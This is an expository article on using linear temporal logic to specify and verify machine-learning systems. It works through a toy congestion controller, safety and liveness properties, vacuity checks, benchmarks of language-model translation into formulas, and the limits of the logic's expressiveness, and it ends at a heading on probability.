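# Linear temporal logic specifications for machine-learning systems: what they can express and how counterexamples are used

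## Traces, temporal operators and the learned system as a repeated decision

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system must behave over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to propositional logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", so that one short formula can describe an endless sequence of events. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed using temporal logic to reason about conventional software. Intel and an industrial standards committee later built their own specification languages on LTL (Vardi, 2008). Researchers now apply LTL to systems whose behaviour comes from training: neural-network controllers, policies learned by reinforcement (trial and reward), and agents built on language models.

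The easiest requirement to check on a neural network concerns a single decision and forbids certain outputs for every input in a given range. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini call this kind of check step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). In their example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a bounded error of the true one. A verifier can check this using only the network, without a model of the room. Step-wise tools are also the most mature, and only three entries in the survey's comparison table handle behaviour over many steps.

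A policy can pass every check of this kind and still fail, because its actions change what it sees next. Small errors can add up, or a series of individually reasonable choices can lead to a bad outcome. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a very large table of rules, which a later proposal compressed into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. A typical one-step property requires a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calls such properties "only sanity checks", since the advisory may change a second later and the aircraft still has to fly the turn.

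Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole sequence of advisories. They started from collisions and computed backwards, second by second, to see whether any could begin with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range. They found such collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which made collisions easier to avoid. The result concerns an early prototype, but checking a property of a single advisory would not have shown whether these collisions were possible.

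A *policy* is the learned function that maps what a system observes to what it does. Requirements over time apply to the *closed loop*, which is the policy together with the environment that its actions change and that supplies its next input.

### A toy controller

A small invented example based on Aurora, a learned controller, will serve throughout. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Aurora to choose how fast a computer sends data into a network. Aurora's neural network reads statistics on the results of its recent choices, such as lost packets and delays, and then raises, keeps or lowers the sending rate. If the rate is too high, packets get lost, and the loss shows up in Aurora's next inputs.

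The toy controller keeps this shape and drops the neural network. At each step it reads the network condition, good or bad, and its own previous action. Then it chooses *up*, *hold* or *down* by four rules:

| Network now | Previous action | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| bad | any | down |
| good | down | up |
| good | up | hold |
| good | hold | hold |

It starts in a bad network with *hold* as its previous action. The network may change freely from one step to the next.

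The toy example has two requirements, both adapted from those that *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) sets for Aurora. The no-reduction requirement is that the system never reduces the rate in a good network. The keep-raising requirement is that, if the network stays good, the system keeps raising the rate from time to time.

Reading the table row by row shows that the no-reduction requirement holds, because no row pairs a good network with *down*. The same check can't settle the keep-raising requirement, because holding the rate once in a good network is sensible, so no single row violates the requirement. Whether the controller keeps raising the rate depends on the sequence in which the rows occur.

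### Traces and transition systems

An *atomic proposition* is a statement that is true or false at one step. For the toy these are *good* (the network is good now) and *up*, *hold* and *down* (the controller chooses that action now). A *trace* is the sequence of states or events in one execution; for LTL, all that counts is which propositions are true at each step. One trace of the toy begins

bad/down, good/up, good/hold, good/hold, bad/down, good/up, …

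LTL in its standard form works on infinite traces. That sounds odd for physical machines, but it suits a program with no natural end. Pnueli complained that earlier work on program correctness treated only programs that take an input, compute and stop, and so ignored operating systems, for which halting is an abnormal event. A sending-rate controller is in the same position. It has no final answer to check, only ongoing behaviour. (For executions that do end, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the last state for ever; a variant of the logic for finite traces comes up later, with recorded executions.)

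A *transition system* describes all the traces at once. Vardi writes it as M = (W, W₀, R, V), where W is the set of states, W₀ the initial states, R the permitted steps between states, and V the assignment that fixes which atomic propositions hold in each state. Each state of the toy pairs the current network condition with the previous action. There are six states, all reachable, and the only initial one is a bad network with previous action *hold*. Each state has exactly two successors, because the controller's action fixes the previous action recorded in the next state, while the next network condition can be either good or bad.

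The same construction works for a neural network, but the state space is much larger. Amir and colleagues encode Aurora, a congestion controller, with states that hold a sliding window of recent statistics and the network's output. Each step drops the oldest statistics and adds new ones. The encoding treats every state as initial because the controller should find a good rate from any starting point. The policy is deterministic, like the toy's, so all the branching comes from the environment.

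A transition system satisfies a formula if every trace from an initial state satisfies it. A single trace that violates the formula, called a *counterexample*, is enough to show that the system does not satisfy it. A system can fail both a formula and its negation, because some of its traces may satisfy the formula while others violate it. For example, the toy system does not satisfy "the network is eventually good", because the network stays bad forever on some traces. It does not satisfy the negation either, because other traces do contain a good step.

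### The syntax of LTL and its four operators

Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (both), φ ∨ ψ (at least one), φ → ψ (if φ then ψ), X φ (next) and φ U ψ (until). The operators F (eventually) and G (always) are abbreviations defined using U.

To give the formulas a meaning, write τ, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of the trace τ", counting steps from 0. The Boolean connectives mean at each step what they always mean. For the rest, Vardi gives these clauses:

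- τ, i ⊨ p if the atomic proposition p is true at step i.
- τ, i ⊨ X φ if τ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- τ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j ≥ i with τ, j ⊨ ψ, and τ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.
- F φ stands for *true* U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The table shows each operator on short traces whose last entry repeats forever. The traces are arbitrary, and the toy system may not be able to produce them.

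| Formula | Plain reading | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G good | the network is good now and at every later step | good, good, … | good, bad, good, … |
| F up | the controller chooses *up* now or at some later step | down, down, up, hold, … | down, hold, … |
| X up | the controller chooses *up* at the next step | down, up, hold, … | up, hold, … |
| down U up | the controller chooses *up* at some step, and *down* at every step before it | down, down, up, hold, … | down, hold, up, hold, … |

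The future includes the present, so F up is true on a trace that starts with *up* and never repeats it. The formula down U up is also true on that trace, because we can take j = i, which leaves no earlier steps to check. X is the only operator that skips the present. Until requires its right-hand side to hold eventually, so down U up is false on a trace that is *down* at every step. Once *up* has held, the formula places no condition on later steps.

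The operators nest, and their order changes the meaning. G F p means that at every step p is true now or will be true later, so p is true infinitely often. F G p means that from some step onwards p is always true. A trace that alternates between p and ¬p satisfies G F p but violates F G p. Pnueli used the pattern G(p → F q), "whenever p, eventually q", to express that an operating system answers every request.

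Pnueli's 1977 paper had only the operators F ("eventually") and G ("always"). Vardi (2025) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* that "next" and "until" came later. Pnueli defined a system broadly, by its states, transition relation and initial state, and remarked that the definition covers robots, engineering systems and even biological systems, provided that they evolve in discrete steps. A neural network that issues one decision a second fits this definition. The difficulty with learned systems is computing the transition relation.

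### Safety, liveness and the shape of a violation

Safety and liveness properties are temporal requirements that fail in different ways. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider defined both precisely in terms of prefixes, the finite beginnings of executions.

A property P is a *safety property* if every execution that violates P has a finite prefix after which nothing can help: however the execution continues, it violates P. In symbols, with σ an infinite execution, σᵢ its first i states and β any infinite continuation,

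σ ⊭ P implies that for some i, for all β, σᵢβ ⊭ P.

A property P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ ⊨ P.

"Safety" is a technical term here and does not refer to how much harm a violation causes. An aircraft that never makes a required turn violates a liveness property, even if the failure is dangerous.

The toy's no-reduction requirement is a safety property. Suppose that someone changed its third rule, so that a good network after *up* gave *down*. The changed controller could then produce

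bad/down, good/up, good/down

and these three steps are the whole counterexample. There is no need to know what happens at the fourth.

The keep-raising requirement is a liveness property, and no such prefix exists for it. A log that shows a good network and a thousand consecutive *hold* actions does not violate it, because the next action might be *up*. Only an infinite trace can be a violation. The toy, with its original rules, has one:

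bad/down, good/up, good/hold, good/hold, good/hold, …

After the single *up*, the controller holds. From then on its previous action is always *hold*, so the fourth rule applies at every step and the rate never rises again as long as the network stays good. The toy controller therefore fails its keep-raising requirement, even though none of its individual decisions is objectionable.

To print or study an infinite trace, we need a finite description of it, usually a *lasso*, which is a stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. In the toy example, the stem is the three states (bad, previous *hold*), (good, previous *down*) and (good, previous *up*). The loop is the single state (good, previous *hold*), which leads back to itself. If a system with finitely many states has a trace that violates an LTL formula, it also has a lasso that violates the formula. The later account of model checking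 explains how to find one.

Loops are often longer than this. *NuSMV 2.5 Tutorial*, the guide by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues to a widely known model checker, gives an example in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. The model satisfies the safety property that both never use the resource at once, but violates the liveness property that a process which asks for it eventually gets it. In the lasso that the tool prints, one process asks and then waits forever while the other repeatedly takes and releases the resource. The loop shows that the property fails because the waiting process, though it keeps getting turns to run, gets them only when the resource is busy.

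In a system with infinitely many states, a counterexample to a liveness property is not guaranteed to contain a loop. For example, an execution of a controller with real-valued inputs can violate the property without ever returning to exactly the same state.

Many requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness. Until is the standard example. A trace that begins *down*, *hold* violates the formula down U up within two steps, while a trace of *down* for ever violates it without any finite prefix showing the violation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of executions whose every prefix can be extended to satisfy P. S is a safety property because any execution outside it has a prefix that cannot be extended to satisfy P, and every continuation of that prefix is also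 outside S. Let L contain everything in P and everything outside S, so that P is exactly the intersection of S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix can be extended to satisfy P, that extension is in L; if it cannot, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Keep raising the rate from time to time" is liveness, but "in a good network, never go five steps in a row without raising the rate" is safety. The toy system violates the second requirement within seven steps: bad/down, good/up, then good/hold five times. An ordinary log can record a violation of this kind, but somebody has to choose the number five and justify it.

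## Writing requirements over input conditions

A requirement for a learned system usually specifies a situation, called the *input condition*, and what the system must do in it. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the system must advise a turn. In LTL, the input condition normally appears to the left of an implication sign. Whoever writes the formula must also decide when the required behaviour is due and how long the situation must last before the requirement applies.

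The names "response" and "precedence" come from Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue of *specification patterns*, which are recurring forms of requirement. Seven forms cover nearly everything that follows. In the table, p and q are statements about a single step, and Xᵏ means k nested X operators.

| Form | Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant under an input condition | G(p → q) | q holds at every step where p holds | A robot with an obstacle directly ahead does not choose "forward" |
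| Next-step response | G(p → X q) | whenever p holds, q holds one step later | After losing packets, a congestion controller lowers the rate at its next decision |
| Response within k steps | G(p → q ∨ X q ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ q) | whenever p holds, q holds now or at one of the next k steps | A collision-avoidance network advises a turn within three steps of an intruder coming into range |
| Eventual response | G(p → F q) | whenever p holds, q holds then or later | A delivery robot with a low battery eventually reaches a charger |
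| Precedence | ¬q U p | q does not happen before p | A language-model agent does not read customer data before it has authenticated |
| Recurrence | G F p | p holds infinitely often | A patrol robot keeps returning to the gate |
| Stability | F G p | from some step on, p always holds | A balancing policy ends up keeping the pole upright |

The toy controller's no-reduction requirement has the simplest form, G(good → ¬down). The controller also satisfies a next-step response, G(down → X(good → up)), which requires it to raise the rate if the network is good one step after a reduction. This formula spans two steps, but a single row of the rule table is enough to check it because the controller takes its own previous action as an input. Many short-range requirements can be checked the same way for policies that, like Aurora, take a window of recent history as input.

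The precedence formula in the table uses U, which requires its right-hand side to happen at some point. An agent that never authenticates and never touches customer data therefore violates the formula, although it has done nothing wrong. The formula (¬q U p) ∨ G ¬q fixes this by allowing for the case where p never comes. Standard examples do not always allow for this case. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists the traffic-light requirement "it must remain red until it turns yellow" with the formula G(red → red U yellow), which a light that stays red forever violates. Another entry in the same list does include the alternative, with the formula G(b → X((c U a) ∨ G c)).

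Recurrence and stability are easy to confuse in English, since "the controller behaves well in the long run" could mean either. In a network that stays good, the toy controller eventually chooses *hold* forever, so it satisfies the stability requirement F G good → F G hold. An engineer might well have written this requirement, because a steady rate in a steady network sounds desirable. But the same endless *hold* makes the controller fail the recurrence requirement that it keep raising its rate.

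### A one-step network query as an LTL formula

The step-wise checks that neural-network verifiers perform are a special case of the first form. Marzari and colleagues describe such a check by a network f, a set 𝒳 of inputs and a set 𝒴 of forbidden outputs. The network violates the property if f(x) is in 𝒴 for some x in 𝒳. In VNN-LIB, a specification language for such checks, 𝒳 and 𝒴 are defined by linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, respectively.

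For the robot with an obstacle ahead, 𝒳 is the set of sensor readings within the allowed error. The network gives each action a score, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The forbidden region is the set of outputs where y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂.

Let p be the proposition "the current input lies in 𝒳" and q the proposition "the current output lies outside 𝒴". The query then corresponds to G(p → q). If the verifier finds no violating input, the formula holds on every trace in every environment, since each step of a trace is one evaluation of f. The converse fails because the closed loop may never produce a violating input that the verifier finds, in which case the formula still holds. The one-step query is therefore equivalent to checking G(p → q) against an environment that can supply any input at any step, which makes the check conservative.

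It is easy to confuse whether 𝒴 should contain the safe or the unsafe outputs. Marzari and colleagues define it as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their robot example they specify it with the condition max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe ones. A verifier that applied both as written would report a violation for every well-behaved network.

### What the propositions refer to

A formula has no truth value on a real system until someone specifies which states make each proposition true. In a transition system, the assignment V specifies these states. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example instruction "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." Many translation tools turn it into F(prop₁ ∧ F prop₂), which has the right structure, but nobody can check it. The robot's software has an action called *search*, an item called *backpack* and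 a place called *loading_dock*. Linking the placeholders prop₁ and prop₂ to this vocabulary is called *grounding*.

For a controller with named numerical inputs, grounding mostly means choosing thresholds. For example, "packet loss is zero" is an equation about one input. Ma and colleagues' translation tool stores each proposition this way, with separate fields for the component, the variable, the relation sign and the value. The threshold is part of the requirement, and a careless choice can mean the requirement never applies. Suppose we define a good network as one that lost no packet in the last step, and the controller runs over a radio link that drops a packet every hour for reasons unrelated to congestion. The network then never stays good forever, so the keep-raising requirement never applies.

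"A pedestrian is ahead" is harder, because no input of a car's policy has that name. A detector, usually another neural network, has to supply the proposition from camera images, and it can be wrong. Write *ped* for the fact and *det* for the detector's report. What people want is

G(ped → brake),

while an engineer with access only to the software can check

G(det → brake).

The formula we want follows from the one we can check if we assume G(ped → det), meaning that the detector never misses a pedestrian. If we assume only that the detector reports every pedestrian within k steps, we can conclude only that the car brakes within k steps. False alarms make the car brake unnecessarily but don't invalidate either argument. Whether the assumption holds depends on the streets and the images taken of them, so it has to be measured. Stating the assumption separately keeps readers from mistaking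 a proof about the policy for a proof that the car brakes for every pedestrian.

### How long the input condition has to last

The keep-raising requirement was: if the network stays good, the system keeps raising the rate from time to time. The eventual-response form looks like a natural fit:

G(good → F up).

This formula is wrong. Consider a network that is good for two steps and then bad for ever. The toy controller produces

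bad/down, good/up, good/hold, bad/down, bad/down, …

The network is good at the third step, so the formula requires an *up* at that step or later, but none occurs. The controller therefore violates the formula even though it behaves sensibly, since raising the rate in a bad network would cause more loss.

Worse, using this formula as a training target would require a very aggressive controller. Suppose a controller never raises the rate when the network is bad, and the network can turn bad at any moment and stay bad. If the controller doesn't raise the rate at some good step, the network may turn bad permanently right afterwards, and the formula fails. So such a controller satisfies the formula only if it raises the rate at every good step.

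The mistake is one of *scope*. The formula applies as soon as the network is good for one step, whereas the English sentence applies only if the network stays good. The intended formula is

F G good → G F up.

If from some step on the network is always good, then the controller raises the rate infinitely often. We can also repair the original formula by strengthening its input condition from "good now" to "good from now on":

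G(G good → F up).

These two formulas are equivalent. An implication a → b is the same as ¬a ∨ b, and the negation of "always good" is "at some point bad", so the repaired formula becomes G(F bad ∨ F up), or G F(bad ∨ up). The other formula becomes G F bad ∨ G F up, because the negation of F G good is G F bad. If infinitely many steps of a trace are bad or *up*, then infinitely many are bad or infinitely many are *up*, so this formula is also equivalent to G F(bad ∨ up).

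The common form is convenient for finding violations because a lasso violates the requirement exactly when its loop contains neither a bad step nor an *up*. The toy's loop meets this condition because it is a single good/hold state.

The intended formula has a weakness of its own. If the network turns bad for one step every hour, for ever, the formula asks nothing of the controller during the long good stretches in between. A deadline helps here, provided that it has the right scope too. The earlier requirement never to go five good steps in a row without raising the rate is

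G((good ∧ X good ∧ … ∧ X⁴ good) → (up ∨ X up ∨ … ∨ X⁴ up)).

The left side of the formula has to cover all five steps. If it contained only "good", the formula would still have the original error, just with a deadline added. The correct version implies the keep-raising requirement and also covers networks that fail occasionally.

Industrial specifications contain formulas with the same questionable form. Ma and colleagues discuss a spacecraft requirement that, in the "inertial navigation valid mode", the output will be set to one of four computations. Their reference answer is G(valid_mode → F output = …), with the four values joined by "or", and their tool always puts an operating mode on the left side of an implication. If the mode ends before the system has set any output, this formula still requires the system to set one later. The English requirement doesn't specify whether the engineers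 wanted this, which depends on the spacecraft.

### Formulas that hold because their condition never arises

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. A car with a covered camera therefore satisfies G(det → brake), because the detector never reports anyone. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, which means that the formula holds only because its input condition never arises. A tool that outputs only "holds" or "does not hold" does not show when this happens.

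The standard tests go back to Beer and colleagues and to Kupferman and Vardi in the late 1990s. The simplest test for G(p → q) is to check G ¬p as well. If the system satisfies G ¬p, then p never occurs and G(p → q) holds regardless of q. The more general test replaces one part of the formula with *true* or *false*, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks again. If the modified formula also holds, the replaced part did not affect the original verdict.

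The toy's no-reduction requirement is G(good → ¬down). Replacing ¬down with *false* gives a formula that means the network is never good, and replacing good with *true* gives one that means the controller never lowers the rate. Neither formula holds for the toy, so both parts of the requirement matter and the toy satisfies it for the intended reason.

By contrast, a vacuous result is desirable for G((bad ∧ up) → X down), which requires the controller to lower the rate at the next step if it raises it in a bad network. The toy also satisfies this formula, even with *false* in place of X down, because it never raises the rate in a bad network. A recovery rule for a mistake that never happens should hold vacuously, so someone has to examine each vacuous result and decide what it means.

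Vacuity is more harmful when the environment causes it. Suppose a team checks the keep-raising requirement, F G good → G F up, in a simulator that injects congestion once a minute. The network never stays good forever, so every controller passes, including one that never raises the rate. The reachability test here is whether any trace of the model satisfies F G good.

Requirements that look fine individually can be vacuous together. For example, keep-raising is F G good → G F up, and the stability requirement is F G good → F G hold. No controller can raise the rate infinitely often and also eventually hold it forever, so the only traces that satisfy both requirements are those on which the network never becomes good permanently. In the congested simulator, a tool would report that both requirements hold, without revealing that they conflict.

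One-step queries have the same problem. If someone sets an input's lower bound above its upper bound, the input region is empty and the verifier correctly finds no violation.

### Translating written requirements with language models

Most requirements are first written in English, and several groups have measured how well language models translate them into LTL. These groups must first decide what counts as a correct translation. Comparing strings is too strict, because F G good → G F up and G F(bad ∨ up) mean the same but share little text. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a formula as correct if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the reference formula. The tool Spot can check this automatically.

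The largest losses in accuracy come from grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind GinSign, splits the task into three steps. *Lifting* replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with placeholders, *translation* turns the lifted sentence into a formula, and *grounding* replaces the placeholders with propositions. The paper's benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has thousands of sentences about a warehouse, a search-and-rescue robot and traffic lights, generated from 43 templates. Given perfectly lifted sentences, a small fine-tuned model in the tool NL2TL produced the right formula every time in all three domains. When the same tool had to turn raw sentences into grounded formulas, its score fell to 54.4% for search and rescue, 60.1% for traffic lights and 46.2% for the warehouse, where "long chair"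 means the object *bench*.

Even 46.2% probably overstates the tool's accuracy. In the warehouse setting, the best prompt got the full list of propositions right for only 13% of sentences. The end-to-end scores nearly match the share of formulas in the same study that give the correct verdict on two sample traces, one satisfying and one violating. A formula about the wrong object can sometimes pass that test. The study also used small OpenAI language models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, for lifting and grounding.

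English and colleagues developed GinSign in response to their own benchmark. For grounding, it uses a small classifier that first picks the action from the system's vocabulary, then picks the arguments from those of the right type, so it cannot produce "deliver the loading dock to the apple". On domains seen in training, GinSign produced correct grounded formulas for 93.4% to 98.3% of sentences, compared with 38.8% to 73.6% for an earlier tool, Lang2LTL. When a domain was left out of training, the score for choosing arguments in that domain (F1, which counts both missed and wrong choices) was between 61% and 73%.

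Real requirements are longer than benchmark sentences and leave more implicit. Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, averaging 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 in academic benchmarks. Prompted directly, GPT-4o translated 49 of them correctly (43.8%). It found 98.5% of the propositions, but made mistakes in how it connected them. In the navigation example above, it left out F, so its formula required the output to be correct as soon as the system entered the mode.

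The paper's own system, Req2LTL, has the model break the sentence into a tree of conditions, then builds the formula from the tree by fixed rules. It reached 88.4% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 65.2% when the model wrote the formula directly, without the tree, so the gain does seem to come from having fixed rules assemble the formula instead of the model.

One of Ma and colleagues' reference answers also differs from its English requirement in some cases, despite two annotators, an expert discussion and a senior engineer's review. The requirement says that an attitude angle shall be a weighted average "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o translated this with a plain negation, which Ma and colleagues mark as an error. Their reference formula uses U (until), which requires one of the two events to happen. A spacecraft that keeps flying with both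 modules and no GPS signal therefore violates the formula, even though it complies with the English.

Work from 2026 shows that many well-formed formulas are still wrong. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar constraints and retrieved examples to small models. For Mistral-7B, these aids raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10.0% to as much as 92.8%, and the share of correct ones from 7.1% to at most 40.0%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its formulas were well-formed and 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. Three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 7.1% and 15.4% on the same test. NeuroNL2LTL also checks whether some trace satisfies each formula and whether the formula is trivial, and 86.2% of its outputs pass every check. Most of those are still wrong, so such checks catch little without knowledge of what the author meant.

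Newer models do better on a more lenient test. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements from real specification documents to six models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They accepted any formula that captured the requirement's meaning. The share of single attempts that were correct ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. At least one of the five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of requirements, but someone still has to identify the correct formula, and a person who can do that reliably could perhaps have written it. The sample is small, and two of the 15 requirements account for a good part of the failures.

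One of those two allowed a manual override except while either of two special conditions, EMCON and HERO, was active. Only 17% of attempts were correct. A typical wrong answer had the form

G((automatic mode ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override permitted).

This formula doesn't constrain the steps where EMCON or HERO is active, which are the steps the exception is about. A system that permits the override at all times therefore satisfies it. The replacement test from the previous section would detect that system, because the formula still holds when *true* replaces the whole input condition, which shows that the condition has no effect. The other hard requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners.

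Results for other formal languages are not comparable with these because they don't measure how hard LTL is. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. For computation tree logic, which is used to reason about branching futures, Newcomb and Ochoa mention a tool with 46.4% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 2% for a prompted model.

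### Learning formulas from example traces

An engineer can supply traces that should satisfy the requirement and traces that should violate it, and let a program search for a formula, instead of describing the requirement in words. Some formula always separates the two sets, since one can be built by combining a small formula for each pair of traces, but that formula amounts to a list of the examples. Learning algorithms therefore look for the smallest formula that fits, measuring size by the number of operators and propositions.

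The smallest formula that fits the examples may not be the intended one. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. The developer only wants the robot not to get stuck in R, and gives A, B, B, … as the good trace and B, R, R, … as the bad one. A learner may return A ∧ X G B, which means "start in A and then stay in B forever". This formula accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one, but it would also forbid most of what the robot should be doing.

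More traces do not always help. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, two processes take turns in a critical section, and an existing learner returned "process 0 is at its first instruction". That is true at the start of every run, so more good runs cannot rule it out. Asking for a formula of the form G φ could produce the statement that process 0 returns to its first instruction infinitely often. Their tool, ATLAS, accepts constraints on the formula's structure, so they asked for G φ with no temporal operators inside φ and as much use of the two critical-section propositions as possible. They obtained G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the processes are never in the critical section together. This is the right answer, but whoever wrote the constraints already had a fair idea of it.

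If all the example traces come from the learned policy itself, the formulas describe what the policy does, including its defects. Every trace of the toy satisfies F G good → F G hold, so a learner given only the toy's traces could return that formula as the specification, which would make the fault a requirement. Someone has to label the endless *hold* as bad, and this takes the same judgement as writing the requirement.

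Learning formulas from finite traces also takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Scarlet, a leading tool until recently, could not reliably find formulas of size above 15. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a tool that lists all formulas up to a size of about eight and then combines them using only "and" and "or". Bolt was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on over 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were no larger in 98% of cases. Because it stops adding temporal operators after the first stage, it can miss formulas in which they are deeply nested.

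Logs can also be wrong. A faulty sensor may record a good network as bad, and a learner that treats every entry as correct will then fit its formula to the fault. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recorded trace with the set of all traces that differ from it in at most k entries, and requires the formula to fit at least one trace in each set. This method produced formulas closer to the true ones than a learner that assumed the logs were correct. However, the engineer has to know k in advance, and the sets grow quickly with it. For a log of 100 steps with four propositions, the set contains 401 traces when k is 1 and 80,201 when k is 2.

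## What the logic cannot express, and what can

LTL cannot express some requirements. A formula applies to one trace at a time and depends only on which propositions hold at each step. A requirement that depends on anything more needs another logic, which usually takes more computation to check.

### Counting steps

Suppose the toy controller must send a status report at every even step, starting with step 0, and may also send reports at odd steps. If p means "a report goes out now", the requirement is that p holds at every even step. LTL cannot express this, a result that *Temporalized logics and automata for time granularity* credits to Wolper (1983).

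The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → X X p), is too strict. It requires p to hold at step 0 and, whenever p holds, to hold again two steps later. If the controller sends one extra report at step 1, the formula also requires reports at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

No other formula expresses the requirement either. Consider the traces on which p holds at every step except step i. These meet the requirement exactly when i is odd. But a formula with n X operators has the same truth value on all of these traces with i greater than n, because each X reaches only one step further ahead and U cannot distinguish a long run of p from a slightly longer one. A correct formula would have to keep alternating between true and false as i grows, so none exists.

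Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) solves the problem by letting a formula introduce a helper proposition q:

∃q (q ∧ X ¬q ∧ G(q ↔ X X q) ∧ G(q → p)).

The first three parts make q true at exactly the even steps, and the last requires p at those steps. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) describes this as a limited form of counting. An engineer can often stay with LTL by adding to the model a bit that flips at every step. If that bit is called *even*, the formula is G(even → p).

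### Clock time

LTL steps have an order but no duration. Suppose the controller must lower its rate within 200 milliseconds of losing a packet. If it decides every 50 milliseconds, the deadline is four steps away, and "response within k steps" can express it. If it decides whenever an acknowledgement arrives, no fixed k matches the deadline. Two traces can then have the same propositions in the same order while only one meets the deadline.

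Metric temporal logic (MTL) gives each step a time and each operator an interval:

G(loss → F[0,200] down).

No algorithm can decide, for every formula of unrestricted MTL, whether some infinite trace satisfies it. A common restriction makes the problem decidable by ruling out single-point intervals. It permits "within 200 milliseconds" but not "exactly 200 milliseconds later".

Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) is more expressive than MTL. A TPTL formula can save the clock's reading in a variable and compare it with later readings. With arithmetic on those readings, it can require p to hold at all even time points, as *A Decidable Timeout based Extension of Propositional Linear Temporal Logic* (2010) explains. TPTL still cannot require every second event inside a time interval to be of a given kind, a property related to Wolper's. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*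 (2026) proves this and introduces a logic that can express the property.

### The size of a violation

Suppose the delay must always stay below 100 milliseconds. The LTL formula is false both on a trace that peaks at 101 milliseconds and on one that peaks at 900. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces atomic propositions with inequalities over numerical signals, so a formula also has a *robustness value*. A positive value means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the trace violates it. The inequality x < c has the value c − x. "Not" flips the sign, "and" and G take the minimum, and "or" and F take the maximum.

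The table applies these rules to five delay readings and two requirements. One is G(delay < 100). The other is a recovery rule, that whenever the delay exceeds 100 milliseconds it falls below 70 within two seconds:

G(delay > 100 → F[0,2] delay < 70).

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in milliseconds | 40 | 60 | 110 | 90 | 50 |
| Value of delay < 100 | 60 | 40 | −10 | 10 | 50 |
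| Value of delay < 70 | 30 | 10 | −40 | −20 | 20 |
| Value of F[0,2] delay < 70 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Value of the whole implication | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

G takes the minimum of a row, so the trace violates the delay limit by 10 milliseconds and satisfies the recovery rule by a margin of 20 milliseconds. The recovery rule would still hold if each reading rose or fell by less than 20 milliseconds.

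The robustness value reflects only the worst moment, so a trace that stays at 110 milliseconds for an hour scores −10 on a 100-millisecond delay limit, the same as a trace that reaches 110 only briefly. If a formula mixes milliseconds with packet counts, taking the minimum means comparing numbers in different units, so someone has to choose how to scale them. Falsification tools use robustness values to steer simulations towards violations.

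### Probability

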